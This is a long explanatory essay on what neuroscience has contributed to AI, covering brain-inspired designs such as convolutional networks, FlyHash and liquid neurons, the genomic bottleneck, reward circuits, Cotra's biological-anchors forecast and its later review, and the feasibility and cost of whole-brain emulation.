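For example, suppose a row of six pixels is dark in the left half and bright in the right half, with values 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9. Subtracting each pixel from its right-hand neighbour gives 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, so the third detector has found an edge. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the results are 0, 9, 0, 0, 0. A unit that takes the largest of the five results gives 9 both times, so it responds to the edge in either place, as a complex cell does.

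In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a similar network to read handwritten postcodes. They replaced Fukushima's learning rule with backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts them all together.

Reusing one detector across an image greatly reduces the number of parameters. On an image of 28 × 28 pixels, a detector covering 5 × 5 pixels fits in 24 × 24 = 576 positions. Training has to find 25 weights if all the copies share them, 14,400 if each copy has its own, and about 452,000 if each unit also connects to the whole image.

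| Feature of the visual cortex | What convolutional networks did with it |
|---|---|
| Each neuron responds to a small patch of the image | kept it |
| Similar detectors cover the whole visual field | kept it and made the copies identical |
| Complex cells tolerate small movements | kept it in many designs, as "pooling" |
| Later areas respond to larger, more complicated features | kept it |
| Neurons communicate in spikes | dropped it |
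| Later areas send signals back to earlier ones | dropped it in the standard design |
| Many types of inhibitory neuron shape the response | dropped it |
| Synapses change according to local activity | replaced it with backpropagation |

Exact weight sharing isn't biological, since a neuron has no known way to copy the strengths of its synapses to hundreds of other neurons. The transfer from neuroscience to machine learning didn't need a wiring map, because recordings from individual cells and a good guess about how those cells connect were enough.

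### Temporal-difference learning and replay

Ideas have also travelled from computing to neuroscience. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, published temporal-difference learning in 1988, drawing on psychologists' theories of how animals come to expect rewards. A program that uses it estimates how much reward will follow from each situation and corrects the estimate by its error:

error = reward now + estimate for the next situation − estimate for the current one

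Suppose a light comes on just before an animal gets juice worth 1. At first the estimate following the light is 0, so the error when the juice arrives is 1. After training, the estimate is 1, and the error at the juice is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The error now occurs when the light comes on, because the animal can't predict the light. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that monkeys' dopamine neurons signal this error. The neurons at first respond to unexpected juice. After training, they respond to the cue that predicts it, and they fire less than usual if the juice fails to arrive.

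Neuroscience's influence on the use of replay in machine learning is less clear. During sleep, cells in a rat's hippocampus repeat patterns of activity from when the rat was exploring. DeepMind's Atari-playing program of 2015 stored past moments of play and trained on random samples of them, and its creators described this as biologically inspired. But Long-Ji Lin had used the technique in 1992 so that programs could learn more from each experience, two years before the best-known recordings of groups of cells in sleeping rats. The biology may have encouraged engineers to use replay, but they probably didn't need it to think of the idea.

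### FlyHash: a search algorithm from the fly's sense of smell

FlyHash is a clear example of an algorithm based on a neural circuit. In *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem*, Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha (2017) applied the layout of the fly's smell circuit to similarity search, which means finding the items in a large collection that most resemble a given one. Comparing the given item with everything in the collection takes too long, so programs often give each item a short tag, called a hash, and compare those instead. Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) tends to give similar items similar tags.

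A fly needs something like this too. If it has learned that a smell leads to sugar, it should also approach a slightly different version of that smell. Its circuit has three steps:

1. About 50 types of receptor respond to the smell, and the circuit adjusts their signals so that a strong smell and a weak one have the same average.
2. About 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells each add up the signals from about six types, which the model picks at random.
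3. A single inhibitory neuron silences all but the most active 5% of the Kenyon cells.

The roughly 100 cells that still fire are the tag. A smaller example has five receptor types and eight Kenyon cells. Each cell adds up the signals from two types, in this order: 1+2, 1+3, 1+4, 2+3, 2+5, 3+4, 3+5 and 4+5. Only the two most active cells keep firing.

| Smell | Receptor signals | Totals in the eight Kenyon cells | Tag |
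|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 1, 6, 2, 2 | 10, 15, 11, 7, 3, 8, 8, 4 | cells 2 and 3 |
| B, very like A | 8, 2, 6, 3, 1 | 10, 14, 11, 8, 3, 9, 7, 4 | cells 2 and 3 |
| C, somewhat like A | 7, 4, 6, 1, 2 | 11, 13, 8, 10, 6, 7, 8, 3 | cells 1 and 2 |
| D, unlike A | 1, 7, 3, 1, 8 | 8, 4, 2, 10, 15, 4, 11, 9 | cells 5 and 7 |

A and B get the same tag, A and C share one cell, and A and D share none. A fly that had linked A's cells to sugar would approach B, might approach C and would ignore D.

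Conventional LSH computes each output by multiplying every input by a random number and adding the products, and it produces fewer outputs than inputs. With five inputs, each output takes five multiplications and five additions. Dasgupta and colleagues count two additions for a Kenyon cell that samples two inputs, so 15 such cells take as much arithmetic as three conventional outputs.

The researchers tested both methods on collections of 10,000 images or words, searching for the 200 items closest to each of 1,000 queries. FlyHash's advantage was largest on handwritten digits. With tags of four active cells, it scored 44.8% on a measure of retrieval accuracy, compared with 16.0% for conventional LSH with four numbers. The advantage shrank as the tags got longer.

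That comparison gave FlyHash much more arithmetic. The digits have 784 pixels, and the network had ten times as many cells, each sampling about a tenth of the pixels:

FlyHash: 7,840 cells × 78 additions ≈ 612,000 operations

LSH: 4 results × 784 pixels × 2 operations ≈ 6,300 operations

In *A Connectome Test of the Fly Hashing Algorithm*, Senge (2026) reproduced the gain, then gave conventional LSH the same amount of arithmetic as the large fly network. LSH did better on every collection. For the digits, however, LSH then produced about 390 numbers per image, while the fly network used four active cells. FlyHash's advantage is therefore its small number of active cells, which might save work on neuromorphic chips, though nobody has tested this. The 2017 paper also included a smaller fly network that used no more arithmetic than LSH and still did better with short tags.

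FlyHash was also hard to use in a search program, which normally puts items with the same tag in one bin and looks only in the nearest bins. Sharma and Navlakha (2018), in *Improving Similarity Search with High-dimensional Locality-sensitive Hashing*, found that FlyHash gave a million images about 860,000 different tags, while a conventional method produced about 40,000. Most FlyHash bins would therefore have held a single image. They fixed this by using a second, shorter tag to choose the bins and the FlyHash tag to rank the items inside them.

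Later methods did much better by learning the connections. *Bio-Inspired Hashing for Unsupervised Similarity Search* (Ryali, Hopfield and colleagues, 2020) kept the fly's expansion and competition between cells, but trained the connections on the data. Each example pulls the most active cell's connections towards itself and pushes those of a lower-ranked cell away, so different cells come to respond to different kinds of item in the data. The scores below are for finding images of the same digit, so they aren't comparable with the 2017 scores.

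| Method | Connections | Score at tag length 4 | Score at tag length 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional LSH | random | 13.8% | 20.3% |
| FlyHash | random | 20.0% | 26.3% |
| ITQ, a standard method that fits its tags to the data | learned | 28.5% | 41.2% |
| BioHash | fly's layout, learned | 49.3% | 54.9% |
| BioConvHash | fly's layout with convolution, learned | 70.5% | 80.3% |

The fly's real wiring, however, didn't help. Senge replaced the random connections with those from four fly connectomes, which cover seven brain hemispheres, and compared each with random rewirings that kept every cell's number of connections. The real wiring did slightly worse than the rewirings, by 1.6% in the typical test. In the real circuit, some receptor types reach far more Kenyon cells than others. In one hemisphere, the average is about 195 and the maximum is 473. Evening out these numbers improved the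 average score by 4 to 6% in every hemisphere. The imbalance may help a fly in ways this test doesn't measure, for example by giving food smells more cells, but these results give engineers no reason to consult the connectome when designing a search algorithm.

### Nineteen neurons that steer a car

Engineers have also taken a wiring pattern from the worm, and in this case they tried the measured wiring first. In *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?* (2018), Hasani, Lechner and colleagues took the circuit that makes a worm back away when someone taps its dish and trained new values for its parameters. They used the retrained circuit to control simulated machines and a real robot.

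Two years later, the same group kept only the general layout of the worm's wiring. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) trained a network with 19 control neurons and 253 synapses to keep a car in its lane. As in the worm, signals pass from sensory neurons through interneurons and command neurons to a motor neuron, but a program draws the individual connections at random.

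The neurons themselves are unusual. An LIF neuron has a fixed time constant, but in these "liquid" neurons it depends on the input:

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) x + f A

Here x is the neuron's activity, A is a constant, and f varies with the input. The effective time constant is τ / (1 + τf). If τ is one second and f is 0, the neuron takes about a second to respond. If the input raises f to 9 per second, the response takes about a tenth of a second. The neuron can therefore react quickly to a sudden change and average out noise when little is happening.

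The figure of 19 neurons is a little misleading because it covers only the control network. According to IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), a convolutional network processes the camera images first, and the whole system has 75,000 trainable parameters. The 253 synapses can account for only a small share of these, so most of the learning capacity is in the convolutional network, whose design derives from the cat's visual cortex. Synced (2020) reports that the system's steering errors were comparable to those of larger conventional networks. Its claimed advantages were robustness to noisy images and the ability to see what each control neuron does. Its developers credit the robustness to the new neuron model and the architecture together, so it is unclear how much the worm's layout contributed.

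Later work followed the liquid neurons more closely than the worm's layout. Solving their equations step by step is slow, so the group derived an approximate formula that gives the neurons' activity directly. *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026) credits liquid networks with flying drones well in conditions unlike those they were trained in. Members of the group also founded Liquid AI, which now makes language models for phones and laptops.

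*Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) describes Liquid AI's LFM2 models as a large-scale version of the liquid approach, but the models contain no liquid neurons. The company's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that an automated search compared many building blocks, including liquid ones, on quality, speed and memory use. The search repeatedly chose short convolutions with a few layers of attention, the main component of today's language models. The 1.2-billion-parameter model has ten convolution layers and six attention layers. The company had good reason to use liquid neurons if they had performed best. However, the search was for small language models on ordinary processors, so liquid neurons might still suit other jobs, such as controlling robots.

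### The genomic bottleneck

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thinks that engineers have taken too little from brains, and that the most useful thing to take is what animals know at birth. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), he points out that a foal walks within hours and a spider is born ready to hunt. An image classifier of the time might train on ten million labelled examples. To get as many in a year, a child would have to ask what something is about every three seconds, day and night. Zador concludes that animals learn quickly because evolution has already structured their brains.

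This structure has to pass through the genome, which is far too small to list a human brain's connections. Each of the genome's 3 billion letters is one of four, so it carries 2 bits:

genome: 3 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 750 megabytes

To list a connection, the genome would have to name its target among 10¹¹ neurons, which takes about 37 bits. Zador assumes 1,000 synapses per neuron, or 10¹⁴ in total:

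connections: 10¹⁴ × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460,000 gigabytes

The list is about 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome, even if the genome encoded nothing else, and 1.6 to 3.2 million times too long with the higher synapse counts given earlier. The genome must therefore encode rules for growing a brain, such as "cells of this type connect to nearby cells of that type". Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

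By the same arithmetic, the genomes of small animals have room for a list of neural connections. The worm's list needs about 7 kilobytes, and its genome holds about 25 megabytes. For the fly, listing the 2.7 million connections with at least five synapses takes about 6 megabytes, roughly a sixth of its genome's capacity. Flies surely use rules as well, because their genome must also encode much else, but the genome's capacity alone doesn't prove that they do.

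Zador argues that the bottleneck may be useful because a short rule can't memorise details, so it is more likely to work in new situations. Koulakov, Shuvaev and colleagues (2022), in *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, tested this by compressing the weights of trained artificial networks into much smaller descriptions, then growing new networks from them. The new networks could perform well before any training, and on harder problems they also adapted better to new tasks. In a real brain, the rules must also give each cell information about its position. In a model Zador co-authored, described by Neuroscience News, cells inherit much of this information from their ancestor cells.

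This affects what an adult connectome is useful for, because the map mixes connections that follow from genetic rules with others that arose by chance or through experience, and a single map doesn't show which are which. Emulating a particular mouse requires all of these connections, but a machine that can learn could leave out the mouse's memories. It needs the rules, a way for connections to change and something to learn from. Benjamin Cowley, a computational neuroscientist who also works at Cold Spring Harbor, told The Transmitter that forcing models to copy a connectome exactly risks missing the general principles.

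Since nobody can read the rules directly from the genome, connectomes may still be the best evidence for them. Finding the rules would mean comparing maps of several animals, preferably at different ages, to see which patterns recur. The job would still be large despite the 750-megabyte limit, because the genome works only inside a growing embryo, whose chemistry turns short instructions into a brain. Biologists would have to understand enough of that process to reproduce its result.

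### The embodied Turing test

In 2023 Zador and more than 20 other researchers, including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, called for much more research on "NeuroAI", the overlap between neuroscience and AI. They proposed an embodied Turing test to measure progress. Turing's original test was whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. In the embodied version, an artificial animal has to match the behaviour of a real one. For example, an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees.

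They reason that movement and perception evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and language over far less time. Zador made the same point in 2019, when he wrote that AI could not match a four-year-old at language or reasoning and was even further from matching simple animals. Language models have since overtaken four-year-olds at language and reasoning without copying a brain, which weakens his claim that only a machine with a brain-like structure could do what people do. His comparison with simple animals has held up better.

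There is some evidence that circuit patterns from animals help with controlling movement. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors* (2024) describes a four-legged robot's controller, with a layout taken from circuits in the limbs and spinal cord of mammals. The robot eventually walked about as well as it did with a conventional network, but the controller needed less training data and far fewer parameters.

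The embodied Turing test is limited as a test of neuroscience's value because it measures only behaviour, so a team could pass it with ordinary machine learning and no neuroscience. The virtual fly, for example, walked convincingly even with a worm's connectome. A better comparison would give two teams the same body, data and computing power, and let only one use brain circuits.

### Mapping the circuits that set rewards

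Adam Marblestone, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal and runs the non-profit Convergent Research, would start with a different part of the brain. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* summarizes his view as a focus on the brain's "reward functions, not its architecture". In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he builds on the work of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem.

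The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and the cerebellum, starts with little built-in knowledge and learns throughout life, much like an artificial network. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and determines what the learning subsystem learns to pursue or avoid. On this view, a squirrel and a person behave so differently partly because their steering subsystems reward different things.

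One difficulty for this theory is explaining how genes can attach a reward or a fear to something an animal has not yet learned about. One possible answer is that a crude innate detector makes the animal flinch at anything small, dark and scuttling, and the learning subsystem then learns to predict the flinch. Eventually the thought of a spider, or even the word, can cause alarm, although the genes contain no concept of a spider.

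Machine learning also offers a reason to study the brain's rewards instead of its wiring. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, note that engineers usually start with a fairly uniform network and let training optimise it for a goal. *Integrating Deep Learning and Neuroscience* quotes Greg Wayne, then at DeepMind, as saying that in such networks "function only weakly relates to structure". The goal and training method are better predictors of what the network computes than its connections are. If the cortex works this way, a perfect map of it would mostly record the result of learning, whereas a map of the steering subsystem might show the goals that guided the learning.

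*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) offers new evidence for the division between the learning and steering subsystems. In recent atlases that sort the brain's cells by which genes they use, the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the hypothalamus and brainstem have the most types of neuron. Chen and Macosko suggest that the learning subsystem grows by repeating the same modules, whereas the steering subsystem needs many specialised parts for its innate functions.

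The atlases fit the theory but don't prove it. A large number of cell types shows that a region is specialised, but not that its circuits compute rewards, and those regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones. Cell types there also tend to be more alike than those elsewhere, so counting them may exaggerate the regions' diversity. Mapping the steering subsystem would take less work than mapping the whole brain, but these regions rely heavily on neuropeptides, so a connectome alone might predict their activity poorly, as in the worm.

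### The bitter lesson

Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning, also made the best-known argument against building more neuroscience into AI. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he reviewed seven decades of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use ever more computing power work best in the long run. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers first built in their own understanding of the problem. This helped for a while but later held back progress, and methods relying on large-scale search and learning did better. Sutton thought researchers should build systems that can make discoveries themselves instead of building in what people have already discovered.

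Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, fit this account well. Google researchers introduced them in 2017 for translation. A transformer compares each word in a text with the others, works out how relevant each one is, and combines information from them accordingly. Its designers took this method, called attention, from earlier translation programs, not from recordings of brains. They also valued the design because it processes many words at once, which suits graphics processors. Other researchers later found mathematical similarities between attention and models of the hippocampus. These similarities interest neuroscientists, but they were found too late to have influenced the design.

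Transformers also overtook convolutional networks at image recognition once they had enough data. In 2020 another Google team cut pictures into patches and gave them to a transformer with almost no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. After training on about 1.3 million images it did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks, but after training on 300 million it did as well or better. The pattern from the cat's cortex had given convolutional networks a built-in structure that saved them from having to learn something a transformer could learn from a large enough dataset.

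Defenders of neuroscience can reasonably answer that data and computing power are often scarce. A robot can't fall over 300 million times, and a phone has little memory, so a design that needs less training or fewer parameters is still useful. Sutton himself noted that modern vision networks had kept convolution while dropping more elaborate ideas about how vision works. Zador would add that evolution was an enormous search, so copying its results reuses computation already done. This works only if researchers can identify which results matter, and the rewired connectomes show how hard that is.

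Marblestone's proposal conflicts least with the bitter lesson, because someone still has to choose the goal of large-scale learning. Developers already design reward signals when they train AI systems, and a better understanding of how brains reward curiosity or kindness might help them do so. The proposal is still at the research stage, and nobody appears to have used a reward function from a mapped brain circuit to train a leading AI system.

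## Whether general AI needs a brain simulation

Developers built today's most capable AI systems without modeling a brain. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, they usually build a large computer, train a network on it to predict text, and then bring out particular abilities with further training. Forecasters have still used the brain to estimate how much computing general AI will need. Their figures measure three different things, so they are easy to misread.

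### Three amounts of computing

| Question | Unit | Estimates for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| How fast must a computer be to emulate a brain in real time? | FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ for spiking neurons, 10²² for compartments with ion channels (Sandberg and Bostrom) |
| How fast must it be to run some program that can do what a brain does? | FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith) |
| How much arithmetic does it take to train such a program? | FLOP in total | 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹, depending on the reasoning |

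Emulating a brain and matching one both require a certain speed, whereas training requires a total amount of work, which a slow computer could also do if it had long enough. The simplest estimate of that total multiplies Carlsmith's speed by the time a person takes to grow up:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

A billion seconds is just under 32 years. xAI's cluster, with a theoretical speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, could do this much arithmetic in 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. But nobody has the program this estimate assumes, which would learn as efficiently as a child and start with everything evolution has built into a newborn's brain.

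Mixing up the quantities can greatly change the answer. Emulating a newborn's brain with compartments and ion channels and raising it for 32 years would take 10²² FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10³¹ FLOP, ten million times as much for the same upbringing. An emulation of an adult would need no training, because the scan would supply what the person had already learned.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast based on training is *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She didn't know how much computing that would take, so she used six estimates from biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has published a guide to the anchors.

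| Anchor | Reasoning | Approximate training total with 2020 methods (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | what one brain computes from birth to age 32, raised because artificial networks learn less efficiently than people | 10²⁴ before the increase, 10²⁸ after |
| Neural network, short horizon | a network about as powerful as a brain, learning from examples that last seconds or minutes | 10³¹ |
| Genome | a similar network with only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, which must wait years to find out how well it did | 10³³ to 10³⁴ |
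| Neural network, medium horizon | examples that last hours or days | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Neural network, long horizon | examples that last weeks or years | 10³⁷ to 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The "horizon" is how long the network must run before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A network that finishes sentences can get feedback almost immediately, but one that runs a company might need a year. For the neural network anchors, the calculation is:

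FLOP/s to run the network × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra allowed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's figure. She estimated the number of training examples from how artificial networks' data needs grow with their size, which gives very roughly 10¹⁵ examples for a network of this size. Training with one-second examples would take 10¹⁶ × 1 × 10¹⁵ = 10³¹ FLOP, and examples a thousand times as long would require a thousand times as much computation.

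Most of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from tiny worms, because they vastly outnumber animals with larger brains. About 10²¹ worms, at 10⁴ FLOP/s each for 10¹⁶ seconds, give 10⁴¹ FLOP. This total leaves out the computing needed to simulate the world the animals lived in, even though some people treat it as an upper limit on what AI could need.

Cotra gave the six anchors 90% of the weight and kept 10% for the possibility that all were too low. She then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how much more companies would spend on it, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Her forecast was centred on the 2050s.

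### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2021 that the amount of computing the brain uses is very weak evidence of how much a different design needs. Computers and brains use energy so differently, he argued, that nobody would forecast AI by asking when engineers could supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. He thought they also use computing too differently for such a forecast. On this view, the computing needed for general AI falls as researchers learn more about building minds, so there is no fixed total to wait for. He also expected researchers to find a new approach before they could afford the one whose computing needs Cotra had estimated.

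Cotra's defenders have a good answer to part of this criticism. Her model let the requirement fall over time, and its anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, so it did not depend on machines matching the brain's efficiency. Computing is also a better guide than electricity, because researchers had measured how reliably networks improve with more computing. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, used the report mainly to argue that transformative AI was likely this century, which did not require the report to name the right year.

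The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that a model with as many parts as Cotra's could depend almost entirely on one or two numbers, and that some of her numbers were little more than guesses. One of his examples was her figure for algorithmic progress, the component she said she had spent the least time on.

### What the forecast got wrong

That figure turned out to be the main error. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast, compares it with data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became about 200% more efficient, so the same training took a third as much computing each year as the year before. She had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 network fell 44-fold in seven years, and she assumed slower progress for a more general system.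 Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 network had become easy.

Her forecasts of spending and computer prices were much closer. Overall, the review puts the growth she expected in "effective" computing, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, at 3.6 times a year, and the actual growth at 10.7 times. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. To get from there to 10³⁵, the effective amount has to grow by a factor of 10¹²:

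at 3.6 times a year: about 22 years

at 10.7 times a year: about 12 years

Cotra's own date was later than the first of these because she didn't expect spending to keep growing so quickly. When the researcher John Crox put the newer growth rates into an updated version of her model, it gave a date of 2030.

Astral Codex Ten says this partly vindicates the method, since correcting one number brings the answer close to what many forecasters now expect. The choice of anchors also mattered less than critics had thought, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. But with anchors so far apart, a reasonable-looking date isn't strong evidence that any of them measures what AI needs. The review finds that the new approach Yudkowsky expected has not arrived, but that he was right to expect AI sooner than the 2050s. His claim that the requirement would not stay fixed has also held up well.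 Cotra's model allowed for some decline, but the requirement fell so fast that the model was still wrong.

### Claude models trained with under 10²⁶ operations

Companies usually keep their training totals secret, so the anchors are hard to compare with real systems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were ahead of every earlier model. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that many recent gains had come from better algorithms and that outsiders had overestimated the computing involved, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

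A total of 10²⁶ is a hundred times the simple lifetime estimate and a hundredth of Cotra's adjusted one. But her figures assume the methods of 2020, so a fair comparison has to convert the total. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year for six years, they improved 3⁶ = 729-fold:

10²⁶ × 729 ≈ 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods

That is about seven times the adjusted lifetime anchor and less than a hundredth of the lowest neural network anchor. So models that do a great deal of skilled intellectual work need far less training than most of the anchors implied. The comparison doesn't settle which anchor was right, because Cotra's target was an effect on the world that today's models may not have had. They also learn very differently from a child. They are trained on text written by millions of people, so they start from the results of many lifetimes of human thinking, and the total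 doesn't include any of that thinking.

Kaplan's data also show why a single number describes training poorly. After learning to predict text, a model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies measured prediction on different text, so comparisons within one company are more reliable than comparisons between the two.

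The 10²⁶ figure does not show that computing power no longer matters. Kaplan said "most" models, which leaves room for the largest ones to have used more, as a reply to backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*. The figure includes reinforcement learning but covers only the training of each model, not the many experiments that finding a better algorithm can take. The independent evaluator METR studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and thought that most of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. Readers can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,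 according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave too little credit to the computers that run experiments. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. He reasons that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done will also buy more computing power for them, and that AI's share of the speed-up then falls from METR's 80% to less than half. If he is right, computing power still limits AI, as Moravec argued, but it does so by limiting the search for algorithms, which in today's AI doesn't involve simulating a brain.

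### Byrnes: find the learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, whose work inspired the proposal to map the brain's reward circuits, expects general AI to resemble the brain, but he doesn't think a lack of simulation hardware is holding it back. He thinks researchers need to work out the brain's learning algorithm, the general procedure by which the cortex and related regions turn experience into knowledge and skill. They could then write that procedure as ordinary software, without simulating ion channels or copying anyone's connectome.

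On this view, the lifetime anchor is the right one once someone understands the algorithm. Training would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, and even a hundred full-length attempts would take only 10²⁶, about the limit that Kaplan gave for most of the 2026 Claude models. Byrnes thinks brain-like AI could arrive quite suddenly because computers powerful enough to run it already exist. He also expects it to come before emulation, because an engineer who understood how the cortex learns could build a learning machine without copying any particular brain in detail.

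Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that a brain could be copied without being understood favours simulation. Evolution may have filled the brain with thousands of specialised tricks that no short algorithm captures. Researchers who tried to extract the principles might leave out something essential, whereas a good enough copy would include it even if nobody had noticed it. The copy of a video-game chip that Jonas and Kording studied shows that copying without understanding can work, at least for a chip.

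### The problem of learning in a copy

Learning is a hard case for the idea that a brain could be copied without being understood. A copy with fixed synapses could not form new memories, so a copy that learns would need rules for how each kind of neuron and synapse changes. A scan of the brain at a single moment can't supply those rules.

To find the rules, biologists would need many records of how a neuron of a given type and state changes in the hours after it receives a given input. They could grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate them, then chemically preserve them and examine their molecules. Each experiment gives one before-and-after pair. A million pairs might cost around $100 million, and a hundred million pairs $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many pairs are needed, or whether neurons in a dish learn as they do in a living brain.

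Simulating the chemistry instead still takes much more computation. One detailed model of a single signalling pathway in one dendritic spine took about ten days to simulate ten seconds on one node of a computing cluster. At that speed, simulating an hour would take about ten years, and the changes behind long-term memory can take hours.

Small errors in a brain simulation could matter a lot. Drugs such as benzodiazepines alter the brain's chemistry only slightly but impair the formation of new memories, as does a lack of sleep. Yet people can sometimes lose a good deal of brain tissue and still talk and reason. So a simulation with slightly wrong learning rules might seem normal at first and then gradually behave abnormally.

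Only a weaker form of the hypothesis is therefore plausible. Copying a brain doesn't require a theory of intelligence, but it does require knowing the local rules of learning. These rules are among the least understood parts of neuroscience, so copying avoids less scientific work than it seems to.

Learning is also a difficulty for Byrnes's argument, because a biologist who knew how every synapse changes might still not see what algorithm the changes add up to. The argument also requires that algorithm to be fairly short. The cortex offers some support for this, since its structure is similar across regions, which suggests that it uses one general method for many kinds of learning. Language models offer more support, since they have fairly uniform designs and learn most of what they know, so intelligence evidently doesn't require thousands of hand-built parts. But they learn by backpropagation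 from enormous amounts of text, which weakens Byrnes's argument because it means a general learner need not use the brain's algorithm.

Byrnes can reply that a person learns to drive or do a new job from far less experience than a language model needs, and keeps learning afterwards. This is a reason to study the brain's algorithm, and it makes his approach the more promising of the two ways to get AI from neuroscience. But it doesn't show that we must understand that algorithm before we can build general AI.

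### Which would come first

The work of emulating a human brain divides into scanning, which records one particular brain, and functional modelling, which finds the rules that make any brain run. Each is useless without the other. Scanning is the easier to plan. At the speed of the best electron microscopes, 20 machines would need about four years for a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times as large:

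80 × 2,400 = 192,000 microscope-years

Expansion microscopy might reduce the scanning time to about 16,000 microscope-years. A one-year scan would then need 16,000 microscopes, perhaps $1 billion to $2 billion in parts, and one or two thousand people to prepare the tissue. The fastest of these microscopes do not yet have the resolution the job requires.

Schons expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, at a cost of about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. Many AI researchers expect general AI well before then. Emulation is expected later partly because far less is spent on it. Fewer than 500 people in the world work on brain emulation, while AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A project with an AI company's budget could produce an emulation sooner, but it would still have to discover the brain's learning rules.

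If general AI came first, it would probably speed up emulation a great deal. Human proofreaders have spent about 3.5 hours on each neuron in a sample of human cortex. At that rate, proofreading all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours. Advanced AI could take over that work, choose better experiments and write faster simulations of the brain's chemistry.

Some steps would stay slow however clever the AI was. Preparing the tissue takes several weeks, and neurons in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can test how they learn. Researchers would also want to emulate at least one mouse before they destroyed a human brain, in case their scans had missed an important molecule. Most of these steps have to happen in sequence, so a human emulation would take about six months from the arrival of general AI even if everything worked the first time,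 and more than a year seems more likely. Both figures are closer to minimums than forecasts, because they assume that billions of dollars of equipment is available almost at once and that working out the learning rules doesn't take far more experiments than expected.

By then an emulation would be an expensive way to get intellectual work done. A simulated synapse that can learn needs more memory than a fixed one, because the program must also track its recent activity. At 20 bytes each, 10¹⁴ synapses take 2,000 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 25,000 Nvidia H100 processors. At $2 an hour per processor, renting them would cost $50,000 an hour, while a skilled person might cost $200 an hour. The emulation would think at about human speed, or perhaps five times faster with good engineering. Developers could try to train a smaller network to imitate it, but nobody knows whether that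 network would keep behaving like the emulation over months of new experience.

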